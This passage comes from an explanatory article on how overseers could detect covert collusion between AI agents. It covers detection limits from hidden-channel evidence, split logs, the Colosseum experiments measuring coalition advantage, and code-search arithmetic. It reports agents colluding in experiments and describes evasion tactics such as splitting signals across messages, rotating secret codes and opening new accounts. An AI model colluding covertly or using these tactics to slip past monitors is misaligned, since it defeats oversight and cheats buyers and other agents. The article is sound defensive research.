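Ghanem gives the example of an ε of 0.005 per decision, which limits a detector to at most five percentage points better than chance. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it could catch at most 6 per cent of colluders.

Ghanem concludes that detection is hopeless below some rate of hidden communication. That rate depends on the length of the log. If the decisions are independent, their values of ε add up. Over 100 decisions, the total in this example is 0.5, and the limit on detection rises from 6 to 51 per cent. By 400 decisions, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and so no longer restricts detection.

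The log also includes the colluders' bids, and colluding earns them extra money only if those bids differ from competitive ones. But to recognise the difference, the overseer must know what competitive bids would have been.

### Logs split between companies

The platform's log may also be incomplete, for example if the agents consult a database that another company runs. One company may then log a message while the other logs the response, so neither can see the link.

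Ghanem estimates how much missing records weaken detection by assuming that each message contributes separately to ε. An overseer that sees a quarter of the colluders' messages then has a quarter of the ε, which halves its maximum advantage over chance. If ε is 0.02 in the full log, for example, that maximum falls from ten percentage points to five.

The estimate can be wrong in either direction if the messages are related. If the colluders repeat one signal in four messages, any one message may reveal as much as all four. Ghanem argues that the estimate overstates the overseer's ability when messages are positively correlated, but in this case it would understate it. If the colluders split a signal so that it appears only when all four messages are read together, one message alone may reveal nothing.

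The companies could give their logs to an independent auditor instead of sharing them with each other, because seeing rivals' bids and plans would make it easier to collude.

### Judging collusion by the result

Another approach is to start from the damage. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, study agents that are supposed to work together on a shared goal, such as dividing up software tasks, scheduling meetings or moving patients through a hospital. Every possible plan has a known score. A group of two or more agents that coordinates its choices is collusive if it lowers the shared score by at least a chosen amount Δ:

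score of the best plan − score of the actual plan ≥ Δ.

If the best plan is worth 100 points and the group's choices reduce the result to 85, the group is collusive for any Δ up to 15. In practice, Nakamura and colleagues compare the result with what the same agents achieve without a private channel, because even honest agents rarely find the best plan.

The definition works only if the overseer can say what the best result would have been. Procurement has no shared score for judging this because the buyer wants low prices and each supplier wants profit. The overseer also doesn't know the suppliers' costs, which only the suppliers know.

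It can also miss colluders who take from other agents without lowering the overall result. In some hospital runs, Nakamura and colleagues told a group of agents to enrich themselves but leave the overall result unchanged. When the group included the agent that controlled supplies, the overall result was about as good as in honest runs, and the group usually came out ahead.

A second measure, coalition advantage, covers this case. The overseer calculates how much more each agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If agents outside the group could have earned an average of 4 more points and those inside only 1 more, the group's advantage is 3.

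The main experiment tested whether agents would collude without being told to. Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they misuse it. They tested 19 models, with ten matched pairs of runs for each. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19, which is weak evidence of collusion because coin tosses would give at least 11 out of 19 about one time in three. On average, the advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.52 to 1.19.

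The agents' conversations changed more clearly. A language model rated them for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the private channel raised its ratings by an average of 0.51. Some of this increase may be ordinary teamwork. In one private message, an agent tells another which task it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicating work. Three people also rated 36 of the transcripts. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the model's on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67), but less well on whether the agents had tried to manipulate others (0.37 and 0.42 on two versions of the question).

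Nakamura and colleagues then ran 50 pairs of runs with GPT-4.1-mini, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They call this result exploratory because they chose the model for its large increase in the main experiment. The rise may not be due to secrecy, since a channel also gives two agents more opportunity to plan.

When Nakamura and colleagues told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. In a simple audit of colluders with such instructions, another copy of the same model read the private channel and reported any deal on the public message board. This cut the average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 in 40 matched pairs of runs.

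The auditor in that experiment knew which channel to read, and the overseer knew which agents might be colluding. On a procurement platform, the overseer would know neither. Ghanem's detector is meant for that case, and Ghanem considers it complementary to measuring results. Measuring results works best when collusion does visible damage, while the detector might find a hidden channel before that damage occurs.

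### Cheap accounts and short records

A bridge player needs years to build a reputation, and a ban can end a career, but a company can run the same agent under a new account within minutes. The new account has no history, so the overseer loses the evidence it had gathered unless it can link the two accounts, as poker rooms do through devices and payments.

One company can also run several agents that appear to be rivals. These agents can coordinate through the company's own computers and leave no messages on the platform, so the overseer would have to rely on their bids or on proof of who owns the accounts.

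Even without new accounts, colluders can spread their communication over many sessions. A detector that starts afresh each session may never collect enough evidence to raise an alarm. Ghanem suggests giving each agent a lasting identifier, then either analysing all its sessions together or adding up the weak evidence from each. Either method would delay detection. A platform could make new accounts less attractive by checking who owns each one or requiring a deposit.

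### Too many codes to search

In the Fantoni and Nunes case, Boonstra and Meester could ignore codes that were too complicated to use at the table, but software agents can use them easily. Two agents that derive their code from a secret 64-bit number could be using any of 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, codes.

Assume that the evidence is as strong as it was for the 85 bridge leads, with a likelihood ratio of 4.4 × 10^19, and that the pair has a 1 per cent prior chance of colluding. If all the codes are equally likely, the odds in favour of the best-fitting code are

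4.4 × 10^19 × (1 / 2^64) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.024,

or about 1 to 42. With a million codes, the same evidence gave odds of more than 400 billion to 1.

More data can make up for this. Suppose that each further signal is binary and follows the code 90 per cent of the time, while an honest agent's would match it half the time. On average, each signal then adds

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

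of evidence. About 23 more signals would raise the probability of collusion to 99 per cent, and about 83 would restore the odds from the million-code case. It takes about 120 to offset the full 64 bits, which means cancelling the whole penalty for not knowing the code.

These numbers are small because each extra bit of evidence halves the number of codes that still fit. But the calculation assumes that the signals are independent, the overseer knows which feature of each message to record, and it can check every code. At a billion codes a second, trying all 2^64 would take more than 580 years, so an overseer would need a shortcut, such as a weakness in how the agents derive their rule.

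The search also only works if the code stays the same. If the agents switch to an unrelated code after every 50 signals, each code leaves only about 27 bits of evidence, too little to pick it out from 2^64 others. Watching for longer does not help, because the search starts again with each new code. If the changes follow a fixed rule, the overseer can treat that rule as the code and combine the evidence, as long as it can still link the agents' accounts.
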